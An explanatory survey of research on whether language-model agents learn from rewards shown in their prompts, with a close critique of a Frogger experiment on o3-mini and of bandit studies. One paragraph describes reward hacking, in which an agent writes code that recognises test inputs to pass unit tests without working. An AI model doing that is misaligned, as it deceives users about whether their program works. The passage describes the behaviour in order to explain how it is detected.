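# Showing or hiding rewards in the prompts of language-model agents

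## What it means to show an agent its reward

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses a series of actions to complete a task. The surrounding software sends the model a prompt that describes the task and the current situation. The model replies with an action, such as a move in a game or a piece of computer code, and the software carries it out and puts the result in the next prompt. In many tasks the software also computes a reward, a number or verdict on how good the action was, and the agent's builder has to decide whether to include it in the prompt. Several research groups, mostly in 2025 and 2026, have compared agents that can read the rewards of their past actions with agents that cannot. Some have put false rewards in the prompt to find out whether agents use rewards at all.

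Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The return of an attempt is the sum of its rewards. In the arcade game Frogger, the player earns one point for each move up the screen, so an attempt in which the frog moves up four times before a car hits it has a return of 4. Researchers often discount later rewards, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ lies between 0 and 1, and setting γ to 1 gives the ordinary sum.

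A trajectory is the record of what the agent saw and did in one attempt. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also includes the rewards in the trajectory, while *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) treats them as separate. The narrower definition is more convenient for experiments on displayed rewards, because the experimenter can change the rewards without changing the trajectory.

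A policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. For a language-model agent the rule has two ingredients: the model's weights, which are the internal numbers that training adjusts, and whatever text the prompt contains. Kwon and colleagues write the policy for attempt number t as

π_θ( · | q, Cₜ), with Cₜ = ( φ(τ₁, r₁), φ(τ₂, r₂), …, φ(τₜ₋₁, rₜ₋₁) ).

Here θ stands for the weights, q for the task description, and Cₜ for the context, the part of the prompt that holds earlier attempts. Each τ is a trajectory, each r is its reward, and φ is the template that turns a trajectory and its reward into text. The context is empty on the first attempt and holds three attempts on the fourth. The weights never change, so θ has no time index, but the policy still changes because the model conditions on a longer context.

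Showing or hiding the reward is a choice about φ. A reward-aware prompt contains the trajectory followed by the reward, while a reward-blind prompt contains only the trajectory, although the environment still computes the reward and the experimenter still records it. The two conditions have no standard names. *Frog Soup* (Li, Hao and Fulop, 2025), whose agent plays Frogger under both, labels them "Rewards: show" and "Rewards: hide". Kwon and colleagues call their reward-blind condition "Trajectory Only".

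### Reward in training and reward in the prompt

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses reward in a quite different way. After the model has acted, the training program changes the weights. In a simple version of the rule,

θ ← θ + η (r − b) ∇ log π_θ(a | s),

where a is the action, s the situation, η the size of the step, and b a baseline such as the average reward. If the action earned more than the baseline, the update makes it more probable in that situation, and if it earned less, the update makes it less probable. Nothing in the formula requires the model to read r.

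The essay *Models Don't "Get Reward"* argues that reward is a means of selecting weights, not something the model receives. In training, the model acts over many episodes, a reward function scores them, and gradient descent changes the weights to make the well-scored actions more likely. On this account, training is more like breeding from the dogs that happen to sit, without giving any of them a biscuit, than like teaching a dog to sit by giving it one. *Reward is not the optimization target* similarly argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" and need not become something the agent values.

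Both essays concern training in which the reward stays outside the model's input. A reward-aware prompt includes the reward as ordinary text, so the argument that the model never sees it no longer applies. The prompt also lacks the guarantee of the update formula used in training, which lowers an action's probability when its reward is low. Instead, the effect of the words "Reward: 0" depends on what the model learned to do with such text during its original training. The model might avoid the action, ignore the number, or copy the action because it appears in the prompt. Any improvement also lasts only as long as the text remains in the prompt.

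An experiment can both show an agent its rewards and train it on them. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) print each past reward in the prompt and, in a separate part of the study, also train the model's weights on reward. A gain in the trained model may then come from the weight updates, from better use of the displayed rewards, or both.

The phrase "in-context reinforcement learning" goes back to *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022). The researchers saved the full learning histories of ordinary reinforcement-learning agents, including their early mistakes, and trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) to predict each action from the history before it. The transformer then improved at new tasks with its weights fixed, using its own growing record of observations,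 actions and rewards.

Moeini and colleagues call such a rise "in-context improvement" and trace the behaviour, though not the name, to work from 2016. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) infers what happens inside the network. It argues that memory of the training tasks cannot explain the improvement, because the test tasks can differ drastically from them, and that the only plausible explanation left is some reinforcement learning process inside the network as it computes its answer. This inference is reasonable for a network trained only on, say, small navigation puzzles. It is weaker for a general-purpose language model, which has been trained on a great deal of code and many game guides, because a few earlier attempts in the prompt may trigger the use of something it learned in training. Moeini and colleagues also report a simpler hypothesis about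 the early systems, that the network merely identified the most similar task from its training and acted as if it were doing that task again.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) nonetheless starts from the hypothesis that pretrained language models already have the ability. Its procedure is deliberately simple. The model answers, a scoring function rates the answer, and the software stores the answer with its score. The next prompt contains the task, the stored attempts with their scores, and a short instruction on how to use them.

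### What a prompt can reveal

"Showing the reward" can mean several things, which give the agent different amounts of information. A prompt is reward-aware only if it contains past rewards. Stating the scoring rule in advance, for example that each lane crossed earns a point, is not enough, but an agent that knows the rule can often work out its own rewards from its trajectory. Even when the reward is hidden, an agent can learn a lot about its success if the trajectory shows a car hitting the frog or a program ending in an error message. A small difference between the reward-aware and reward-blind conditions may therefore mean either that the agent ignores rewards or that the trajectory already gave it much the same information.

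The most detailed display shows the reward for each step. Schmied and colleagues use a game with a row of buttons whose average payouts are unknown, and each line of the history gives the step, the button and the reward, as in "Step=0 Action=green Reward=0.3". A running total carries the same information if the agent sees every update, because subtracting each total from the next gives the reward for that step. In ScienceWorld, a text game of elementary science tasks that recurs in these studies, the simulator keeps a score with a maximum of 100 and defines the reward for a step as the change in that score.

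A score per attempt is coarser than a score per step. Kwon and colleagues give a coding agent the share of unit tests (small automatic checks) that its program passed, but a score of 0.6 doesn't show which lines were wrong. The problem is worse in a long game, where an agent that sees only the total for a fifty-step attempt has to guess which steps earned it. Sparse reward arrives only at the end of an attempt, while dense reward can arrive along the way. These terms describe what the environment computes, so a designer can still show the agent only the sum of a dense reward.

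Finally, a prompt can state the reward in words. Kwon and colleagues divide the range of scores into four equal parts and print "failure", "partial failure", "partial success" or "success". *PlugMem* (2026), a memory module for agents, has a language model write each step's reward as a sentence or so about how the action helped or hindered the goal. Such a sentence may include information that a number doesn't, such as a diagnosis. If an agent improves after reading it, the diagnosis may be the cause, so the experiment no longer isolates the effect of the reward.

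### Telling a reward-user from a copier

Suppose an agent has tried action A three times, with rewards 1, 0 and 0, and action B once, with reward 1, and must now choose again. Three simple agents would choose by different rules. A reward-user picks the action with the higher average reward, a copier picks the action that occurs most often in its history, and a novelty-seeker picks the action it has tried least.

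When the prompt shows the true rewards, A averages 1/3 and B averages 1, so the reward-user picks B. The novelty-seeker also picks B, while the copier picks A. An observer who sees the agent choose B cannot tell whether it used the rewards or just wanted a change. Flipping the rewards while keeping the actions the same gives A rewards of 0, 1 and 1 and B a reward of 0.

| Rewards in the prompt | Reward-user | Copier | Novelty-seeker |
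|---|---|---|---|
| True: A 1, 0, 0; B 1 | B | A | B |
| Flipped: A 0, 1, 1; B 0 | A | A | B |

Under the flipped display the reward-user and the copier coincide. Neither display separates all three agents, but the pair does, since only the reward-user changes its choice when the numbers change. (The definition by averages matters. An agent that compared totals would find A and B tied at 1 under the true display.)

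Hiding the rewards is a weaker test than flipping them. When the rewards are hidden, the copier still picks A and the novelty-seeker still picks B, but the reward-user falls back on some default. If that default is B, it makes the same choice with and without the rewards, so the comparison doesn't reveal that it uses them whenever they are shown.

An experiment with random rewards needs many repetitions. If each of the four numbers is 0 or 1 with equal chance, there are sixteen equally likely displays. A has the better average in seven, B in seven, and two are ties. Over many draws, the reward-user therefore chooses A and B about equally often. An agent that tossed a coin would do the same, so to tell the two apart, the experimenter has to compare each choice with the numbers the agent was shown.

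Some language models do copy the action that appears most often in their history. Schmied and colleagues gave Google's Gemma 2 models histories from a ten-button game, with one button repeated up to a hundred times, and classified the next choice as "frequent", "greedy" (the highest-reward button tried so far) or "other". With ten buttons, these can all be different buttons, so a single history with true rewards reveals more about how a model chooses than it would with two. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the frequent button 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time and mostly chose the greedy button, which had the drawback of leaving many buttons unexplored.

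*Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) tested even smaller models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. When the prompt included a failed tool call and its error message, every instruction-tuned model tested became more likely to repeat the call. Explicitly instructing the models not to repeat it did not help. These models are very small by current standards, so the result may not apply to large ones, but it shows that a model can imitate a failure shown in its prompt.

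The prompt itself can make a model seek novelty. On some rounds, Song and colleagues instruct the model to give an answer different from all its previous ones. A model that obeys won't repeat its failed answers, whatever scores are shown beside them.

### Where the swaps come from

Replacing true rewards with flipped, random or missing ones is an idea from earlier research on in-context learning, in which examples in a model's prompt change its behaviour without changing its weights. A typical prompt in that research contains film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review for the model to label.

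Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in the prompt's examples with random ones across twelve models. Accuracy fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points and stayed higher than with no examples. The models were evidently using other information in the examples, such as the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the answer format. This is the precedent for randomising rewards. If an agent improves as much with random rewards as with true ones, something other than the content of the reward produced the improvement.

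*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) uses flipped labels to test whether a model will follow a consistent but false pattern, which random labels cannot show. Guessing gives 50% accuracy in a two-way task, so a model scores below 50% if it follows the flipped labels and above 50% if it ignores them. When every label in the prompt was false, the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, while the small models mostly stayed at or above 50%.

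*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) repeats the exercise on small models, whose answers matched the inverted labels in about 52% of cases on two film-review datasets. That is close to chance, which suggests that the conflict confused the models more than it taught them anything. In a two-way task, no answer can match both the true label and the inverted label, so the 0% rate of such answers that the paper emphasizes would hold for any model.

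The analogy between labels and rewards has limits. A label is the answer itself, so a model can follow it by copying. To follow a reward, which only judges an answer, the model must also prefer the answers that did well. A capable model may recognise that a program marked 0 is correct and disregard the mark for good reason. If flipping the rewards does not change the model's behaviour, an experimenter cannot tell whether the model rejected them as wrong or never used them.

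Kwon and colleagues flip a reward r by replacing it with r_max + r_min − r. On a scale from 0 to 1, this turns 1 into 0 but leaves 0.5 unchanged, so the flip has little effect on middling scores. For the random condition, they draw rewards from those that occur in the task, so the prompt still looks normal. Removing the reward field also changes how the prompt looks, so the random condition is the better control for the mere presence of a number.

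The effect of a reward is harder to isolate when the agent adds its own attempts to the context as it goes. If a false reward changes the second attempt, the third prompt contains a different trajectory, and after ten rounds the two conditions differ in far more than their rewards. Kwon and colleagues therefore also run a version with a fixed context, in which every condition shows the same trajectories. This isolates the effect of the reward, but it also prevents the reward from steering the agent towards attempts worth learning from, which might be its most useful effect.

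### Three separate questions

Suppose a coding agent sees the share of unit tests each of its programs passed, and that share rises from 0.4 to 0.7 over ten attempts. Its performance has risen, but establishing this takes some care, because the best score so far can never fall and tends to rise even if the agent guesses afresh each time. Song and colleagues plot both the best score so far and the quality of the current attempt, which is the measure relevant to learning.

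Only a swap or a reward-blind control can show whether the reward caused the rise. The agent may have improved because its earlier programs reminded it of the right approach, and in Kwon and colleagues' experiments it improved almost as much when the rewards were false or missing. This is partly why researchers who accept the same measurements could still disagree about whether to call the process "reinforcement learning". Moeini and colleagues define the term broadly enough to include imitation learning, so an agent that improves by copying demonstrations could qualify, while Kwon and colleagues require that the reward itself act as the learning signal.

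An agent may also exploit the reward against its purpose, which is called reward hacking. The tests stand in for what the user wants, which is a program that works. An agent can raise its pass rate by writing code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs, but such code fails on everything else. To detect reward hacking, the designer needs both an observed reward, which the environment returns, and a hidden reward, which measures the intended result. A swap will not reveal it, because a reward can cause either honest or dishonest improvement. Hiding the reward does not rule it out either, since an agent that can read the test file can learn how to pass the tests without seeing a score.

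## The Frogger agent with its points shown and hidden

Li and colleagues had o3-mini, a small reasoning model OpenAI released in January 2025, play Frogger with and without its past rewards in the prompt. At one setting, the total score was twice as high with the rewards shown, and they concluded that reasoning models "can learn from past rewards and improve their policy". The scores, prompts and written reasons they published support a weaker claim.

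### How the game pays

The player moves a frog from the bottom of the screen across five lanes of traffic to a riverbank. The frog then crosses five lanes of river by landing on moving logs and turtles, and reaches a row of five home bays. The trip takes twelve forward hops. The frog dies if a car hits it, if it falls in the water, or if it takes longer than 30 seconds.

Besides the 1 point for each forward hop, Arcade History's *Frogger [Model PB5300]* lists 5 points for a frog that gets home, 20 for bringing a "lady frog" along, and 100 for filling all five bays. These bonuses mattered little for o3-mini. In the games for which Li and colleagues print a score for each life, the best life earned 11 points, one hop short of home. In practice, then, a total over five lives is a count of forward hops. A total of 45 means the frog averaged nine hops up the screen per life, which is about the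 middle of the river.

For comparison, random play earned 8 to 10 points over five lives. A deep Q-network, a standard reinforcement-learning agent that learns from the screen image, averaged about 15 after 5,000 training games. This training was deliberately short, so o3-mini looks better here than it would against a fully trained network.

The frog loses no points for dying, and the game even seems to award a point for the hop that kills it. In one printed life, the frog was on the starting row, just below the first lane of cars, when the agent chose to move up for the last time, and the life ended with 1 point. In another, the frog was on the riverbank, six hops up, when it moved up once more and finished with 7 points. Most likely, the game awards the point before it registers the death. If so, "UP, reward 1" in a prompt is evidence that the frog moved up, but not that the move was safe.

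### Eighteen settings

Li and colleagues first gave screen images to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models could find a gap in the traffic but misjudged its width and steered the frog into cars. For the main experiment, the researchers therefore used software that turns each frame into a list of objects with their positions and sizes. The list leaves out the score, the number of lives left, the home bays and the boundary between road and river.

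They then tested eighteen settings, varying the reasoning effort (low, medium or high), the number of past steps in the prompt (0, 3 or all), and whether the prompt showed or hid the rewards. The paper states some totals in its text and only plots the rest.

| Reasoning effort | Past steps | Rewards hidden | Rewards shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 | higher | lower |
| Low | 3 | 13 | plotted only |
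| Medium | 0 | 32 | plotted only |
| Medium | 3 | 29 | plotted only |
| High | 0 | 22 | 45 |
| High | 3 | 15 | 35 |
| High | All | slightly above 20 | 20 |

At high effort, showing rewards roughly doubled the total when the prompt contained 0 or 3 past steps and slightly lowered it when the prompt contained all of them. At low effort with 0 past steps, showing rewards hurt performance. Li and colleagues attribute this to a bias towards risky moves that had earned a point before, and say the bias weakened when the prompt contained three past steps. They suggest that showing rewards with the full history slightly lowered the total because the model had too much to process and the long record drew it towards actions that were both frequent and rewarded.

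The doubling looks less impressive beside the medium-effort results. With rewards hidden, o3-mini scored 32 at medium effort but only 22 at high effort, and with three past steps the score fell from 29 to 15. It is odd that more reasoning lowered the scores, and Li and colleagues give no specific reason for it. The doubling is therefore measured against two unusually weak baselines. The best score with rewards shown was 45, compared with 32 for the best with rewards hidden. With three past steps, the high-effort agent that saw its rewards scored 35, compared with 29 for the medium-effort agent that did not.

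Effort alone predicted little of the model's total score. Across settings, the correlation between the number of tokens (word fragments) it produced and its score was 0.355, which corresponds to about 13% of the variation. The settings differed most at high effort. QwQ-32B, an openly available reasoning model, scored 17 in a single run with three past steps and no rewards.

### What "0 past steps" leaves in the prompt

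The prompt labeled "0 past steps, rewards shown" still includes the most recent reward. A sample in the supplement has a single line with the step number, the last action, the reward for that action and the objects now on the screen. In the sample, the last action was NOOP (do nothing), the reward was 0, and the frog was at (79, 171), the starting row. Below the line are instructions describing the model as an expert gamer and directing it to choose the best action to beat the game. The prompt does not include an explanation of how the game awards points.

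The reward-blind version keeps the last action and the objects and leaves out only one number, the reward. When the reward is shown, the agent can see whether an upward hop earned points. It may also learn what earns points in general, though a model that reads a list of frogs, cars, logs and turtles has probably already recognised the game.

An agent with 0 past steps sees only its latest reward, so by its third move it can no longer see the reward for its first. It could not have learned by accumulating experience, and its scores didn't improve over the 45-point game, in which its five lives earned 9, 11, 10, 8 and 7 points. The gap between 22 and 45 points comes from a difference between the two prompts that was there from start to finish. Only the agents with all past steps could have learned from everything that had happened to them, and showing them their points lowered the score slightly.

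The rise from 15 to 35 with three past steps is also puzzling, because an agent that knows the scoring rule can already work out its recent rewards from the frog's height in the earlier lines. Displaying the rewards adds emphasis more than information. Emphasis can change what a language model does, so the rise is possible, but "the model learned from feedback it would otherwise have lacked" describes it poorly.

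### Reasons written just before a death

The supplement prints the agent's written reason for the last move before each of the frog's deaths in four games. These moves are a sample of the agent's failures, so they leave out the dozens of safe hops that produced the 45 points.

| Game | Points in lives 1 to 5 | Last move was UP | Reason mentions a past reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high effort, 0 past steps, rewards shown | 9, 11, 10, 8, 7 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
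| The same, with a written reflection added | 8, 5, 2, 1, 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| o3-mini, high effort, all past steps, rewards shown, told to explore | 2, 1, 3, 7, 8 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| QwQ-32B, 3 past steps, rewards hidden | 2, 8, 3, 3, 1 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

In the first life of the 45-point game, the agent first justifies moving up by citing the positive reward for its previous upward move. It then argues that UP limits the frog's exposure to vehicles and lines it up with the logs and turtles ahead. But the frog scored 9 points in that life, so it was already in the river, where there are no vehicles, and the agent doesn't check whether there is anything to land on. Its reasoning is worse in the second life, where it again cites the last reward and considers a small step to the right for a "more secure alignment" with a log, but decides to go straight up instead.

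For its third reason, the agent cites the reward and notes that the frog is well placed for a log in the top lane of the river. If the fatal hop earned a point here too, the total of 10 means the frog landed one lane below that log, so the agent had checked the wrong lane.

The agent's last two reasons in this game do not mention rewards. In the fourth life, it correctly refuses to move up because no log in the next lane covers the frog's position. It steps left instead, and the frog dies. Li and colleagues mention that objects in the frog's own lane vanish from the list, so the agent may not have seen the edge of the log the frog was standing on. In the fifth life, the agent moves up from the riverbank to get closer to the lady frog. Three steps earlier, it had moved left to line up with a turtle in the next lane. The turtles had kept moving since then, but its final reason doesn't mention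 them.

The high-effort agent relied on a past reward in three of its five last moves, and it didn't properly check the landing in any of the three. This fits poorly with the explanation that low effort makes the model copy rewarded actions while high effort lets it use rewards well, but doesn't refute it, because the safe moves might look quite different. Li and colleagues write that they have released the full trajectories for every setting, so anyone could count how often the agent cites a reward before a safe hop and before a fatal one.

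The evidence for a bias towards frequent actions is even weaker. Li and colleagues propose this bias to explain why longer histories lowered the score even with rewards hidden, and they cite a sample reply in the supplement. That sample comes from a game with 0 past steps and rewards shown, and the reply justifies moving up by the rewards, without mentioning how often the agent had moved up before. The supplement also prints the same reply under a second prompt with different instructions. The reply can't belong to either prompt, because it describes step 58 with the frog two lanes up, while the prompts are for steps 55 and 56 with the frog on the starting row.

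Frogger is a bad game for telling the two biases apart. Schmied and colleagues could separate a preference for frequent buttons from a preference for high-reward ones because their buttons gave different rewards. In Frogger, UP is the most frequent action, the one that earns points and the only way home, so an agent that copies frequent actions, one that follows rewards and one that plays sensibly will all press it most of the time.

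### Does the cited reward explain the move?

QwQ-32B could not see any rewards, but it still chose UP as its last move in four lives out of five, as often as o3-mini did in the 45-point game. It said it was trying to escape the cars and reach the logs. Once it added that earlier upward moves had been successful, which it could have inferred from the frog's positions. In its last life, it noted a gap between two cars from x = 10 to x = 82 and judged that the frog, at x = 79, was safely inside. The frog is seven pixels wide, so it stuck out of the gap by four. QwQ-32B is a different model with a different history in its prompt, so this is only a rough control, but it shows that an agent can make a reckless move without seeing rewards, and that reward isn't needed to explain why an agent chooses UP.

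The model's "reasons", as Li and colleagues print them, come from a field in its final answer. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, the developer documentation for this type of model, explains that a model first produces reasoning tokens, more of them at higher effort, and that developers cannot see them in raw form. The final answers are 232 to 416 tokens long, while the hidden reasoning behind them, where the supplement counts it, ranges from about 5,500 to 14,800 tokens. The printed text may summarise what decided the move, or it may be a presentable justification for a move chosen on other grounds, a possibility that experiments with betting tasks make hard to dismiss.

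A direct test would change the displayed reward from 1 to 0 at one saved position. If the agent then stopped to check the next lane, the reward had influenced its choice, but not if it still moved up and only dropped the sentence about the reward. Li and colleagues did not try this, and hiding the number for a whole game is no substitute because the two games soon diverge. The false and random rewards that Kwon and colleagues used with other tasks are closer to such a test.

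### Exploring and reflecting

Li and colleagues tried two variations to see whether other instructions would help. In the first, they used the high-effort setting with all past steps and rewards shown, and told the model that it was a curious gamer whose goal was to explore. The agent scored 21, compared with 20 for the standard prompt. All five of its last moves were UP, and all five reasons mention past rewards for moving up. In the second life, just after losing a frog on the road, the agent justified stepping back into the traffic by citing the rewards from earlier upward moves. Those rewards were real, but the prompt showed no negative reward for losing a frog, so the agent could infer a death only from the frog's sudden return to the starting row.

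The agent scored 2, 1, 3, 7 and 8 points over the five lives of this game. The rise is consistent with the agent learning from its history, which had grown to about 45,000 tokens by the last life, but five scores from a single game could easily rise by luck.

For the second variation, o3-mini read the whole record of the 45-point game and wrote advice for the next player. With this advice added to the prompt, the total in the same setting fell to 21. The advice was mostly sensible and vague. It told the player to line the frog up with a gap before moving, wait for good moments, and avoid needless sidesteps. It also treated the lady frog as a stationary marker of the final safe zone, but the coordinates place her in the second lane of the river, with three more lanes between her and home.

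Li and colleagues blame missing details. They say the agent followed the advice and moved sideways to line up with the next lane, but it didn't know that objects in its own lane were invisible, so it hit cars beside it or stepped off into the water. The printed moves fit this account fairly well. Three of the five last moves were sideways, compared with one of five in the original game.

A fourth death shows that the agent also could not tell which direction a car was moving, because with 0 past steps it saw only one frame. The frog was at x = 72, so its right edge was at 79, and a car in the first lane began at x = 80. The agent wrote that there was no dangerous overlap and moved up. In the supplement's sample prompts, the cars in that lane move left, towards the frog, by about two pixels per step.

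The fall from 45 to 21 may still have little to do with the reflection. This setting was chosen because it had scored highest of eighteen, and that score was likely due in part to luck, so a second game would probably have scored lower even without the advice. The paper doesn't report a second game without it.

### One game per setting

Each reported total seems to come from a single game. For each of the four games in the supplement, the scores from the individual lives add up exactly to the total in the text (45, 21, 21 and 17). Li and colleagues report no repeats, averages or error bars for any of the eighteen settings.

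Farama, which maintains the standard Atari simulator, points out that Atari games like Frogger are entirely deterministic unless the experimenter adds randomness, for instance by making the simulator sometimes repeat the previous action. But the language model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. If the frog hops a moment later in one game than in another, it meets different traffic, and from then on the two games have little in common.

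The spread of the printed life scores gives a rough estimate of how much this matters. If the lives in a game were independent, a five-life total would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 points in the 45-point game and 6 to 7 points in the other three. The difference between two such totals would have a standard deviation of roughly 7 to 10 points. The 1-point gap between the exploring agent and the standard one is therefore too small to be evidence of a difference. Gaps of 20 and 23 points are two to three standard deviations, more than luck would usually produce in a single comparison planned in advance. But the experiment contained nine such comparisons, the authors emphasised these ones, and a standard deviation estimated from five lives is itself unreliable.

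Li and colleagues also saved ten games played by o3-mini to help train a deep Q-network, and the totals ranged from 12 to 35 points. That 23-point range is as wide as the gap between 22 and 45. Li and colleagues don't state which settings produced the ten games, and they extracted the objects by a different method, so some of the spread may come from differences in set-up. Even so, someone who picked two of these games at random could have found a "doubling" without changing anything.

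Showing the reward probably had some effect at high effort, since the results for both of the shorter histories point in the same direction. The size of that effect is unknown. The claim that the effect reverses at low effort rests on one pair of games, so it deserves very little weight.

### Newer tests on Atari games

Nobody appears to have repeated the Frogger comparison with a newer model. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) uses a simplified Frogger on a 10-by-6 board, but its basic task gives a reward of 1 for reaching the top row and 0 if a car hits the frog. This avoids the flaw in the Atari game, where "UP, reward 1" is misleading because a fatal hop can still be rewarded.

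*AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the Frogger comparison, though it uses other games. Models played from screen images with either the standard prompt or one that left out all written notices of rewards, lost lives and resets. The study covered four games and two models, with ten runs for each setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the stronger model, showed no statistically significant difference in any game. In Pacman, for example, it averaged 31.6 points with the notices and 26.7 without them. Gemini 2.5 Flash did significantly better with the notices in two games, scoring 2.3 points instead of 1.5 in Breakout and −9.0 instead of −11.8 in Fishing Derby.

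This result is only loosely comparable to the Frogger pattern, which it appears to reverse. In Frogger, the display helped the agent that reasoned more. Fu and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning switched off, so they tested nothing comparable to o3-mini's high setting. Their reward-blind prompt also revealed some information about rewards, because it still included clips that the software had selected for having earned one. And in Breakout the useful notice was probably the one about lost lives. After losing a ball, the player has to press a button to serve the next one, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes waited instead when it received no message that a new life had begun.

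The Pacman scores also varied widely between runs. The standard error of 5.4 points over ten runs implies a standard deviation of about 17 for individual runs, more than half the average score. If Fu and colleagues had run Pacman only once per setting, as in the Frogger experiment, they could easily have reported that showing the rewards doubled the score or halved it.

The newer evidence supports Li and colleagues' view that agents tend to repeat an action that was once rewarded. In the shooting game Assault, GPT-5.4 Mini hit a target by firing upwards and was notified of a positive score. It kept firing upwards after the remaining alien had moved out of line, writing that its recent shots had been hitting. Fu and colleagues had another model check a random sample of moves for this type of error, in which the agent follows old text that conflicts with the current screen. The judge found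 such errors in 15 of 67 failures by the two weaker agents and 2 of 41 by the two stronger ones. The old text included more than rewards, but the result suggests that the bias is real and shrinks as models improve.

Longer histories often hurt performance here as well. Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning did nothing in 48.8% of its turns in the second half of Breakout runs when the prompt contained the full history, compared with 0.7% when it held only a few selected clips. *CheeseBench* (2026), which tests models on text versions of experiments designed for rodents, also found that shorter histories tended to work better. Higher reasoning effort did not reliably raise scores in *AtariBench* either. Fu and colleagues examined 50 failed turns by GPT-5.4 at each of two effort levels and found that about 70% at both levels involved a wrong action caused by misreading the screen. More reasoning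 did not fix moves based on a wrong idea of where things were, and several of o3-mini's frogs died because of the same kind of error.

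## Repeated bets and stated penalties

A multi-armed bandit is a simpler test of whether an agent uses its rewards than an Atari game is, because it has no screen to misread. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", a slang term for a slot machine. An agent chooses repeatedly among a few options, or arms. Each arm's payout varies randomly around an average that the agent doesn't know. After each choice, the agent sees what that arm paid, but not what the others would have paid. Its choices never change the arms, so it only has to learn which one pays best on average.

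In Frogger, the frog's position revealed most of its points even when the prompt hid them. In a bandit, a history without rewards lists only the buttons pressed and contains no information about payouts. An agent that reliably does better than guessing must therefore be using the rewards, unless the button names reveal the answer. An agent that does badly may still be using every reward it sees.

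### Exploration, exploitation and regret

Suppose there are five buttons. One pays 1 point with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, while each of the other four pays 1 point with probability 0.4. Over 100 rounds, an agent that always pressed the best button would expect 60 points, and an agent that pressed buttons at random would expect 44. The difference, 16 points, is the random agent's regret. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) gives the general definition,

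L(T) = E[ Σₜ (R* − R(aₜ)) ],

where T is the number of rounds, R* is the average reward of the best option, and R(aₜ) is the average reward of the option chosen in round t. Because the formula uses averages, a lucky payout from a bad button doesn't reduce regret.

The agent has to explore, pressing buttons that may turn out to be poor, to find the best one, and exploit, pressing the button that looks best, to use what it has found. Pressing every button five times takes 25 rounds and adds 20 × 0.2 = 4 points of regret. If the agent then settles on the best button, its regret stays at 4. If bad luck leads it to settle on another one, the remaining 75 rounds add 15 points, and its total of 19 is worse than the random agent's.

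A greedy agent presses each button once and then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far. There is a 40% chance that the best button gives no reward on its first press, and an 87% chance that at least one of the others does give one. Both happen in about 35% of games, and the greedy agent then never presses the best button again, even though it has read every reward correctly. The best button's average stays at 0, while the average of a button that has given a reward once can never fall back to 0.

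The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, avoids this trap by adding a bonus for uncertainty. In a common version, each button's value is its average reward plus √(2 ln t / n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number of times the agent has pressed that button. Suppose that after ten rounds button A has averaged 0.6 over eight presses and button B has averaged 0.5 over two. Their values are about 1.36 and 2.02, so UCB presses B, while a greedy agent would press A. *Think Longer to Explore Deeper* explains that UCB's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, and that no algorithm can do better than logarithmic growth in the long run. Going from 100 rounds to 10,000 roughly doubles logarithmic regret, but it raises the regret of an agent stuck on a bad button in the example from 20 to 2,000.

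### Raw histories and summaries

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all from 2023 or earlier, on this same five-button problem. The study varied five features of the prompt. The most important one here is the history, which was either a raw list of every past choice and its reward or a summary of each button's number of presses and average reward. The prompt could also hint at the need to balance exploring and exploiting, and could have the model reason in writing before answering.

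Payouts are so noisy that total points over 100 rounds are a poor measure of skill. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted the games in which the agent never pressed the best button in the second half, which they call suffix failures. A suffix failure is a sign of lasting trouble, because an agent can't learn that a button is good once it has stopped pressing it. The results below are for GPT-4, with ten games per prompt, and for two algorithms.

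| Agent | Rounds in which it chose the highest average so far | Games with a suffix failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, raw history | 52% | 50% |
| GPT-4, raw history, written reasoning | 78% | 50% |
| GPT-4, raw history, hint | 59% | 70% |
| GPT-4, summary | 99% | 60% |
| GPT-4, summary, hint, written reasoning | 93% | 30% |
| The same, with a second reminder to reason | 69% | 0% |
| Greedy algorithm | 100% | 48% |
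| UCB | 76% | 2% |

GPT-4 chose the button with the best record in about half the rounds when it saw a raw list, and in 99% of rounds when the summary gave it the averages. But the summary did not make GPT-4 explore. The model behaved like the greedy algorithm, including its tendency to permanently abandon the best button.

A smaller test with GPT-3.5 supports this reading, and it is better controlled because the agent's own choices could not affect its history. Krishnamurthy and colleagues generated histories of 30 rounds by pressing buttons at random or by running one of two standard bandit algorithms, then had the model choose once. It picked the button with the best average in 34 to 50% of cases when it read the raw list and in 82 to 94% when it read the summary. Both formats show the agent its rewards, so the gap comes from having to add them up, and a prompt that shows rewards can fail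 just because it leaves this step to the model.

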